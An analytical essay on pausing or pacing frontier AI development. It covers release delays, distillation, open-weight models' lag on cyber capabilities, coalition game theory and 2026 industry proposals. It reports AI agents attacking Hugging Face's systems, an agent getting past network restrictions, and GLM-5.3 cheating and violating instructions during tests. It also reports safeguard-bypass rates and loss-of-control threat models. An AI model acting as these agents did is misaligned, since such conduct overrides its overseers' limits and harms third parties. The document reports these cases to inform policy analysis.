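Under the second policy, companies keep building at full speed but test their models for longer before releasing them to the public. ChinaTalk gives an example in which following the United States is worth about six months of progress to China. If American companies hold their models for an extra six months, Chinese developers wait six months longer for new models to learn from, so the balance between the two countries may hardly change.

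Suppose, for illustration, that American companies start nine months ahead of Chinese companies and release their models two months after finishing them, so their public models are seven months ahead. They then delay every release by another six months. The result depends on how much that delay also slows Chinese companies.

| Share of the delay passed on to Chinese developers | American lead in public models | American lead including unreleased models |
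|---|---|---|
| None | 1 month | 9 months |
| Half | 4 months | 12 months |
| All | 7 months | 15 months |

The true lead never shrinks, and it grows if the followers depend on new releases. But in the first row, Chinese models would look almost level to the public, and American companies could lose customers and political support for the policy. ChinaTalk doesn't count a release delay as slowing AI development, because capabilities keep growing just as fast. The delay also doesn't reduce the risks of models that companies use internally.

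### A seven-month lead during a pause

A complete pause is a harder test. In this hypothetical example, a leader seven months ahead stops for a year. The table gives distances in months of progress at the leader's pace before the pause.

| Follower's speed during the pause | Leader's lead after 6 months | Follower draws level after | Position after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.0 | 7.0 months | Follower 5.0 ahead |
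| Half, from the first day | 4.0 | 14.0 months | Leader 1.0 ahead |
| Falls gradually to half | 2.1 | 9.7 months | Follower 1.1 ahead |

The first two rows differ in whether half the follower's speed comes from the leader's help. If it does, and the follower loses that help at once, the leader is still narrowly ahead at the end of the year. But a leader that stops training doesn't usually withdraw its existing models. The follower can keep learning from them until it matches them, so the help would fade as the gap closed. The third row assumes that the help fades in proportion to the gap, *g*, which makes the follower's speed ½ + *g*/14. The follower then catches up in about 9.7 months (14 × ln 2).

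If the leader slowed to half speed instead of stopping, a follower that kept its own pace would catch up after 14 months. If half the follower's speed depended on the leader's, the follower would slow to three-quarters of its old pace and need 28 months.

None of the estimates shows that Chinese developers owe half their speed to American ones. The Institute for Progress estimated how far behind China is, and its figures suggest that China's own research trails America's by 13 months but moves at the same pace. If so, a Chinese developer could use distillation to approach the leader quickly during a pause, but its own research would take 13 months to reach the leader's level, so a 12-month pause would barely preserve the lead.

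A six-month pause leaves the leader in front in all of these cases. The result of a 12-month pause depends on how well the followers can do alone, and past lags provide little evidence about that.

### Reasons the followers might not slow down

Some followers are already trying to depend less on the leaders' models. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has barred its AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven cites a Chinese report that he thinks copying Claude can keep narrowing the gap but makes it hard to overtake. Chinese developers also lead in research on making models more efficient. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, disputes the White House's claim that distilled models always fall short of the originals, citing the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. But its successor, GLM-5.3, still trailed the best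 closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index, so the example is better evidence that followers can excel at particular tasks than that they are about to take the lead.

American companies have made distillation harder by hiding their models' reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that simulated attackers recovered hidden reasoning in 54 per cent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. These are the companies' own tests, although Tom's Hardware cites a report that hidden reasoning has become a problem for DeepSeek.

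Even when a developer hides its model's reasoning, customers can still see what the model does, such as which files Claude edits and which tests it runs when it works on their software. A follower can train its own model on those actions, check the resulting code by running it, and improve the model further with reinforcement learning. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical defences alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil.

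Stronger defences could work against the leaders by pushing Chinese companies to build their own supply of expert data and training environments, which cheap access to Claude gives them a reason to put off. CNAS thinks that supply is underdeveloped, which would slow Chinese developers if American models suddenly became unavailable. Beren thinks it could grow quickly if they needed it.

China's own chips could also reduce its dependence, but probably not soon. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16 per cent of its AI chips for 2026. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Chinese hardware is improving quickly but that controls on chipmaking equipment still make it costly to produce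 at scale. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI thought in its essay on efficiency that the capability gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, though it was less certain about later years. Domestic chips are therefore a stronger argument against a slowdown of several years than against a pause of a few months.

Chinese priorities might change as well. In testimony to a congressional committee, Kyle Chan said that China's policymakers and industry focus more on efficient models, wide adoption and uses in the physical world than on a single race to AGI. They chose those priorities partly because they lacked chips and money, and while the United States was pulling ahead. A short pause would leave them little time to develop for themselves what they now take from American companies, but a slowdown announced years in advance would give them the time and a reason to do it.

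## What a trailing developer can spoil

A trailing developer can make a pause fail by overtaking the leader. If it can also do serious harm while still behind, a count of dangerous developers has to include those behind the frontier.

### Two views of trailing developers

According to one view, only frontier developers matter. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that the companies spending the most on computing power will usually be the first to encounter a dangerous capability, before anyone has tested a safeguard against it or warned the likely victims. By the time a trailing developer reaches the same capability, people have had months to study it, and the leaders have stronger models and more chips to use against anyone who misuses it. If AI allows somebody to dominate everyone else, that will also be one of the leaders.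 On this view, including trailing developers would make an agreement harder to reach and add little safety.

The opposing view is that harm depends on what a model can do, whether or not a better one exists. An attack that locks a hospital out of its patient records does just as much harm if the attacker's model is six months old. Leaders may also have handled a capability safely only because of precautions that a later developer skips.

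In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that about five months later anyone could download Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which has strong abilities of the same kind. In the researchers' simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, though they also acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

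Dangerous capabilities don't always appear first at the frontier. Pilz and colleagues note that training an early version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, took about a thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Similar specialised tools could help someone design a biological weapon, so a small developer might be the first to build a dangerous tool.

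### Hazards of rank and hazards of level

The two views fit different hazards. A hazard of rank arises because one developer is ahead of the others, while a hazard of level arises because a model has reached a certain capability, no matter how many others have reached it. To tell them apart, we can ask whether a model would still be dangerous if a rival had a much better one.

| Hazard | Type | Developers to count |
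|---|---|---|
| A lead large enough to dominate everyone else | Rank | Those close enough to take the lead |
| A war started for fear of such a lead | Rank | The leading state's developers and their nearest rivals |
| Loss of control over the world's most capable system | Rank | Those near the front |
| Loss of control over any system past a certain level | Level | Everyone who will reach that level |
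| AI-assisted hacking | Level | Everyone who will reach that level before defences are ready |
| AI-assisted biological attacks | Level | Everyone who will reach that level |

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) names three dangers of a race between the United States and China: being overtaken, starting a war, and losing control of AI. A company 18 months behind has little influence on the first two, because no government would go to war out of fear that such a company was about to dominate the world.

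Trailing developers matter more to the risk of losing control of AI when the leaders hold back. If the leader builds the first uncontrollable system and it causes a global disaster, the disaster comes before trailing developers can build their own. But if the leader recognises the danger and holds back, every developer that later reaches the same level must hold back too. Pilz and colleagues warn that falling costs would keep spreading the ability to build such a system, greatly increasing the risk that somebody eventually does.

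Trailing developers can already build models that disobey, though this is much less serious than a loss of control. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found the model violating its instructions during tests.

### How soon open-weight models follow

For hazards that depend on how capable a model is, rather than on whether it leads the field, a developer's lag behind the frontier indicates when that developer will become dangerous. Open-weight models matter most here because their developers give a capability to everyone at once.

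A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes a model's weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that users can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and can run copies on private machines that nobody monitors. If Z.ai regretted publishing GLM-5.3, it could remove its own download page but not the copies other people had made.

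Z.ai did take some precautions. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that the company announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August 2026 but planned to wait about two weeks before releasing it, to finish security checks and strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai also said only verified users would have access to the most sensitive functions. Critics told CNA that such safeguards are harder to enforce once people can alter the model themselves.

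Several organisations have measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses Epoch AI's cyber index, which the table compares with other tests.

| Test | Open-weight model | Level it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, January to May 2026 | Best available each day | Earlier closed leaders | 4 months on average |
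| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
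| Epoch AI's cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier | 6–7 months |

Some of the variation comes from how researchers decide that one model has caught up with another. For the four-month average, Epoch AI recalculated its index many times from random samples of the test scores. It counted an open model as level with an earlier leader if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of them. This rule is generous, especially when the scores are noisy. When Epoch AI required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher than the earlier leader's, the average lag rose to six months.

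The tests also measure different skills. AISI's short tasks cover skills such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Its simulated networks require a model to plan and carry out a long attack. One has 32 steps spread over about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 lagged further on this than on the short tasks. AISI considers the longer lag weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan. The simulated networks have no active defenders, while a well-protected company's network would.

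Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3, which nobody had independently verified when CNA reported them, also suggest that open models do worse on longer tasks. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding software flaws, slightly above the 83.8 per cent scored by Anthropic's Mythos 5. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4 per cent against Mythos 5's 78.0. In another test of building attacks, increasing the time from two hours to six raised the number of tasks GLM-5.3 completed by 25, from 105 to 130, and the number Mythos 5 completed by 66, from 181 to 247.

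Epoch AI's cyber index combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model builds attacks. This helps explain why the index shows a longer lag than the four months on AISI's short tasks. The frontier also jumped in April 2026, when Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's index. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released before the jump, and AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat it.

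Four to seven months is therefore a reasonable range for cyber capabilities. The true lag could be longer, because leaders keep some of their best models private, or slightly shorter, because AISI made no special effort to get the best results from the open models. AISI did not test biology, so the same range can't be assumed to hold there. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards block fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it was compared with, but that finding doesn't show how much the model's answers would help an attacker.

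American policy has so far focused on the leaders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in August 2026 that the White House's voluntary framework reviewed some closed frontier models for cyber risk but did not seem to cover open ones.

### What falling costs do

A capability also spreads without any published weights, because it becomes cheaper to build. Pilz and colleagues describe this with a simple relation:

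performance = *f* (money spent on computing power for training)

The function *f* improves over time because a dollar buys more computing power and better methods get more out of that power. This has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys better performance, which also benefits the leaders. Pilz and colleagues adapted both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to training data.

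The cost of training a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and that better methods halve the computing power needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these rates would halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance about every six and a half months.

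The next table uses that rate to estimate when poorer developers could train a model as good as the leader's current one. The last column assumes every developer's spending also triples each year, roughly the long-run rate for frontier models.

| Budget compared with the leader's | Wait if budgets stay the same | Wait if all budgets triple each year |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 22 months | 12 months |
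| One hundredth | 43 months | 23 months |
| One thousandth | 65 months | 35 months |

Image recognition is only a rough guide to language models, but the 12 months in the first row is close to the 11 months that the Institute for Progress's rule gives for a tenfold computing advantage.

If budgets stay constant, a developer with a tenth of the leader's money reaches the leader's starting level after 22 months. By then the leader can train a model that would have cost ten times its budget at the start, so the gap between them is unchanged. The access effect increases the number of developers who matter for hazards of level, while the performance effect helps the same few stay in front, where hazards of rank arise. If the leader increases its spending faster than everyone else, it widens its lead but doesn't delay the others in reaching its starting level.

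Leaders may lose this advantage where better performance stops being useful. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, which left the best developers almost no room to improve while everyone else caught up. If improving a model beyond a certain level didn't make it more useful for making a pathogen, trailing developers would eventually be as dangerous as leaders in that respect.

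Open-weight models remove most of the remaining cost, because users pay only to run them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. Larger open models are also cheap to run. By AISI's estimate, a long attempt at attacking a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten developers may be able to build a dangerous model, but if one of them publishes it, millions of people may be able to misuse it.

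### Whether leaders can prepare defences in time

One argument for ignoring trailing developers is that their lag gives the leaders time to prepare defences. If those defences are ready before a capability spreads, developers who reach it later can do little harm with it.

The number of developers that matter therefore depends on how long the defences take. Suppose again that six developers are 0, 2, 5, 9, 14 and 20 months behind the frontier, and that defences against a new capability are ready six months after the leader reaches it. Three developers will have the capability before then, for a combined 11 months (6 + 4 + 1). If the defences take 12 months, four developers will have it, for a combined 32 months (12 + 10 + 7 + 3). If the developer five months behind publishes its weights as soon as it has the capability, the public will have it for one month before six-month defences are ready,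 and for seven months before 12-month defences are.

The reply is most plausible for hacking, because a model that can find a flaw can also help to repair it. Fasano and colleagues say that the defenders with early access to Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* summarises a paper on 13 large companies with this access. They disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws relative to a comparison group of Chinese technology companies, but only about 40 per cent more relative to other large companies outside China. Anthropic chose the 13 companies, so early access may not explain the whole difference. The paper also counts only disclosed flaws and doesn't measure how many computers became safer.

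The worst predictions had not come true by late October 2026. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. He expected more attacks, but thought they would speed up an existing trend rather than create a new kind of risk. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures then followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it.

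The lack of a disaster could mean that the defences worked, or that open models were not yet good enough to cause one. Hacktron's *php2shell* supports the second explanation. Hacktron, a security company, gave five models a working attack on PHP and asked them to adapt it to a new target. PHP runs roughly 69 per cent of websites whose programming language outsiders can identify. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in about six. None of the three open models succeeded, though GLM-5.3 had more than 20 hours. This is a single test by one company. Hacktron also suggests that hackers find it hard to make money from most of what they steal.

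Open models did better in another test that Mediafax reports. The evaluation company Vals had models break into simulated company networks. DeepSeek's model completed 73 per cent of the objectives, while a restricted OpenAI model completed 81 per cent. The gap was wider when the models had to go through one company's network to reach another's. DeepSeek's model cost $2 to $3 per attempt, against $17 to $46 for OpenAI's.

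After a flaw is found, somebody also has to write a fix, and users have to install it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) examined security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to the browser's users. Such a fix shows an attacker where the weakness is. GLM-5.3 turned these fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. A browser maker can respond by delivering updates faster, but Hacktron points out that some organisations leave systems unrepaired for months or years. A critic of open models told The Next Web that hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, can't change their tactics in a week.

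Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. A lead of four to seven months may therefore be enough to protect widely used software that updates quickly, but probably not old systems with few maintainers.

Biology is a harder case. Pilz and colleagues observe that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker one. A vaccine also has to be tested, manufactured and distributed, and better software can speed up only some of that work. Governments could instead restrict what an attacker needs, for example by screening synthetic DNA orders and controlling laboratory equipment. These controls would be useful regardless of who had the best model, but a few months is little time to introduce them in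 every country where an attacker might buy supplies.

A lead helps least against loss of control. Developers who can't control their most capable systems can't rely on them for defence, and any weaker systems they do control may not be strong enough.

The leaders' defence also depends partly on their lead, which a long pause would shorten. Even after losing their lead in capability, leaders with more chips could still run many more copies of their models to look for flaws or attacks. This would help only where extra searching is enough to stop an attack.

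### How a harmless laggard can reduce safety

A trailing developer can make the world less safe just by catching up, even if it never misuses anything or publishes a dangerous model. Suppose a leader insists on staying at least two months ahead of its nearest rival. If the rival is seven months behind, the leader can take five extra months for testing, but that falls to two if the rival closes the gap to four months.

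This pressure depends on how close the rival seems, which may differ from its actual position. NDTV reports that when Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached first place on Arena's coding leaderboard in July 2026, David Sacks argued that the United States should not slow AI development with excessive regulation. On the broader ECI, Kimi K3 was an estimated four to five months behind. A model that leads one popular ranking can therefore weaken support for safety rules even if its developer poses no real threat to the leader.

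The pressure can also pass from one company to another. Suppose A is three months ahead of B, and B is four months ahead of C. C gains two months by copying B's methods. B skips two months of safety testing to restore its lead over C. That brings B within a month of A, so A skips two months as well. The gaps are then the same as at the start, but A and B have each given up two months of safety testing. C would have no such effect in *Racing to the Precipice* when capabilities are public, because only the top two teams matter there. This chain occurs only if B could lose something to C, such as customers.

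Trailing developers can also weaken a leader's reasons for restricting a model it has already built. If attackers can download an equally capable model, the restriction keeps a useful tool from honest customers and protects almost nobody. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a warning. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep powerful hacking capabilities from people who would misuse them.

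That conclusion was premature if it meant restrictions had become pointless. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking that June, but CAISI judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In Hacktron's test that autumn, Claude Mythos 5.1 completed an attack that no open model could, so there was still a reason to restrict access to Mythos.

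## Whose restraint would be enough

Anthropic needed nobody's permission to restrict access to Mythos. Slowing progress at the frontier is harder, because any company able to take the lead can undo the effort. But a group may gain by holding back even if some of its competitors never join. In 1973, the economist Thomas Schelling described how to calculate the minimum size of such a group.

### The minimum coalition

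Schelling considered *n* identical players who each either hold back or race. Let *P* be each player's payoff when everyone races, and let *R*(*k*) be the payoff to each restrained player when *k* hold back and the rest race. The minimum coalition is the smallest *k* for which

*R*(*k*) > *P*

Suppose there are five developers, and each adds two percentage points to the chance of a disaster unless it holds back. Every developer would lose 100 in a disaster, and a developer that holds back gives up 5. If *k* developers hold back, each of them avoids an expected loss of 2*k* but gives up 5, so they gain only if there are at least three of them. If three agree to hold back, each is better off by 1, and the two that race are better off by 6. A member that left the agreement would save 5 and lose only 2, so the three would need some way to keep each other in it.

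Real developers are unequal, so it also matters which of them join. Let *uᵢ*(*C*) be what developer *i* gets when the members of group *C* hold back and everyone else races. The group gains from restraint if

*uᵢ*(*C*) > *uᵢ*(∅) for every member *i*

where ∅ means that nobody holds back.

Suppose five frontier developers are level with each other and three others trail them. A coalition considers pausing for 12 months while outsiders continue at their old pace. Every member gains 3 for each month the frontier is delayed, because the delay leaves more time for safety work. A member loses 1 in business for each month it pauses. It loses another 2 for each month the pause adds to its lag behind the frontier.

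If one of the five refuses, the frontier is not delayed at all and every member loses 36. If all five join, the result depends on the lag, *L*, of the nearest outsider. When *L* is less than 12 months, the outsider catches up after *L* months and is 12 − *L* months ahead by the end, so each member gets

3*L* − 12 − 2(12 − *L*) = 5*L* − 36

This is positive if the nearest outsider is more than 7.2 months behind. If nobody outside can catch up within the year, each member gets 24. The table shows each member's payoff as the trailing developers join, closest first.

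| Lags of the three trailing developers, months | Five members | Six | Seven | Eight | Minimum coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 12, 15 | 9 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 5 |
| 6, 9, 12 | −6 | 9 | 24 | 24 | 6 |
| 3, 6, 9 | −21 | −6 | 9 | 24 | 7 |
| 1, 4, 7 | −31 | −16 | −1 | 24 | 8 |

A shorter pause needs fewer members. With these payoffs, the nearest outsider's lag has to exceed 60 per cent of the length of the pause, which is 3.6 months for a six-month pause. The smallest sufficient coalitions in the four rows would then have five, five, six and six members. Five members would also be enough for the full year in the second row if the outsider six months behind slowed to half its speed once it had nobody to follow.

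More generally, if *b* is the benefit of a month of delay, *c* the loss from a month of pausing and *d* the loss from a month of falling behind, the 60 per cent becomes (*c* + *d*)/(*b* + *d*). Raising *d* from 2 to 20 increases the figure to 91 per cent. A government that expects a rival to dominate it would therefore need to include almost everyone who could catch up during the pause, while a company worried about losing customers could leave some of them out.

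### Which rivals the developers say they need

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, Anthropic acknowledged in June 2026 that one developer could pause more easily than several, but thought this would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. It said a meaningful pause would need "multiple well-resourced labs" at the frontier. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that these labs would have to be in several countries and stop under the same conditions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI argued the same week that no single laboratory, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI, and that democratic governments should set the rules.

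In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research, but did not ask for a pause. They made the request because, they said, every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

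Senior people at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta signed, but they disagreed about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, though he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Signing also didn't commit a signatory's employer. Meta's chief AI scientist signed in July, but in September Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown.

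On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps, each involving a larger group than the last. First, Anthropic would act alone to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said that pacing did not mean halting training, and the only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone does not slow the company down much.

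The replies that day were friendly but not very specific. Sam Altman agreed with the need to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

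*Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on the partisan news site Freedom Bunker, reports that Zuckerberg said laboratories could police themselves without anyone's permission or a cartel. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also resisted the proposal. The Brussels Times describes the division as commercial as much as philosophical. A commercial motive fits Nvidia, which sells chips to the companies that would slow down, and Meta, which was gaining quickly on its rivals and would have lost its chance to overtake them. It doesn't fit Google, which was also behind at the time.

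In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin describes Anthropic and OpenAI as being in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. But if both would slow down with that assurance, they are playing an assurance game, and each treats the other as pivotal.

The Chinese government rejected the proposal. According to the Global Times, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" when asked on 14 September about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States. Amodei also wanted tighter export controls and measures against distillation, so he was asking China to accept a limit on its pace while making it harder for China to catch up.

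On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that this voluntary agreement covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. More American companies signed it than had supported Amodei's proposal, including Meta and Nvidia, whose heads had opposed the slowdown two weeks earlier. But the accord is weaker than the proposal because its measures don't limit how fast a company may develop AI.

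### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies have written similar conditions into their safety policies. According to Semafor, under the Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to pause over inadequate safeguards if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommends some measures for the whole industry, and the company's adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them too.

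Anthropic's condition is the hardest for several developers to meet at once. Even if every developer adopted it, it could bind at most one of them at a time, because two companies can't both be significantly ahead of each other. Pausing would also shrink the lead that the condition depends on. If a company counted two months as a significant lead and was three months ahead of a rival that kept going, it would be free to resume after pausing for one month. A condition like OpenAI's depends on what rivals do rather than where they rank, so it could bind every company at once as long as none of them released a dangerous system without safeguards.

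Anthropic has rarely had the kind of lead its policy mentions, judging by public scores. At the start of September, it was less than a month ahead of OpenAI on the ECI. It still delayed its next model that autumn, so the lead condition does not fully predict what it will do. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, and OpenAI's clause may change as well.

### What rivals did when one company paused

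OpenAI unintentionally tested how rivals respond to a pause. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after another agent got past its network restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause nearly all other work in which its most capable models used tools. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

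OpenAI's competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. But OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in September, and Freedom Bunker reports that it unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes after Opus 5.5. Anthropic had also paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks that summer. OpenAI therefore never fully stopped, and Anthropic, its closest rival, wasn't going at full speed either.

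Then all three companies released flagship models within ten days: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and Google's Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. All the scores below are from version 5 of Artificial Analysis's index, including those for models released before that version.

| Date | Anthropic's best of these models | OpenAI's | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
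| 22 September | 59 (Opus 5.5) | 57 (GPT-6 Astra) | 2 |
| 9 November | 65 (Fable 5.2) | 57 (GPT-6 Astra) | 8 |
| 17 November | 65 (Fable 5.2) | 62 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 3 |

The gap widened while OpenAI had no new flagship and then nearly closed, so OpenAI's ranking recovered within two months. But OpenAI might have ranked first without the pauses.

OpenAI's rivals kept releasing new models after it paused, but this does not prove that Anthropic or Google exploited the pauses. Flagship models take months to build, so most of the work on the November models probably began before the September pause, and both companies might have released them on the same dates anyway. Better evidence would be an internal decision to release a model earlier, start an extra training run or pursue OpenAI's customers because OpenAI had stopped.

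OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, says that the pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other laboratories had comparable standards. OpenAI has an interest in portraying its restraint as a sacrifice, but embedded evaluators could help with its uncertainty about rivals by confirming to each company that the others were keeping their promises.

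Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. It had moved the start of pretraining, the longest stage of building a model, from November to January to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable ones. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But smaller-scale research continued, which recovers some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

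A company may not need partners for a six-week pause. With the payoffs in the worked example, it could gain from pausing alone if its nearest rival were more than 25 days behind. Real payoffs may differ, and so may the gaps between unreleased models.

Outsiders can't easily check the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The critic accepts that there was some delay, because the company had told investors in October that it was delaying a model by more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But rivals deciding whether to match the delay would still need to know how long it is.

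Anthropic and OpenAI published different proposals within hours of each other that day. Amodei wanted a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman wanted to restrict how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, with limits that could rise as safety improved. A company might be well below OpenAI's limit and still break Anthropic's.

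### Four possible coalitions

The next table compares four groups that could hold back. It shows how soon the closest outsider could catch up if a group's members stopped completely and the outsider kept its pace. The times come from the lags on the ECI and the Intelligence Index. They would be longer if outsiders depend on the leaders' work.

| Coalition | Closest developers left out | Time until one could draw level |
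|---|---|---|
| The four companies whose heads endorsed pacing | Meta, Moonshot | A few weeks to five months |
| All American developers, by law | Moonshot, DeepSeek | Four to nine months |
| The United States and China | Mistral | 17 to 21 months |
| A wide treaty | Secret projects | Depends on enforcement |

**Leading companies alone.** A voluntary pact could start soonest, but it might violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, which prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could regard a pacing agreement as competitors restricting output or slowing innovation. Existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection. A company can decide on its own to delay a model and tell the public, but it takes a legal risk if it exchanges promises to delay with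 a competitor, as an assurance game calls for.

Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver to allow such talks, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. That suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to develop models could also delay better or cheaper ones to protect their profits. A waiver limited to safety, with officials present, would reduce that danger but would make the companies depend on the government again.

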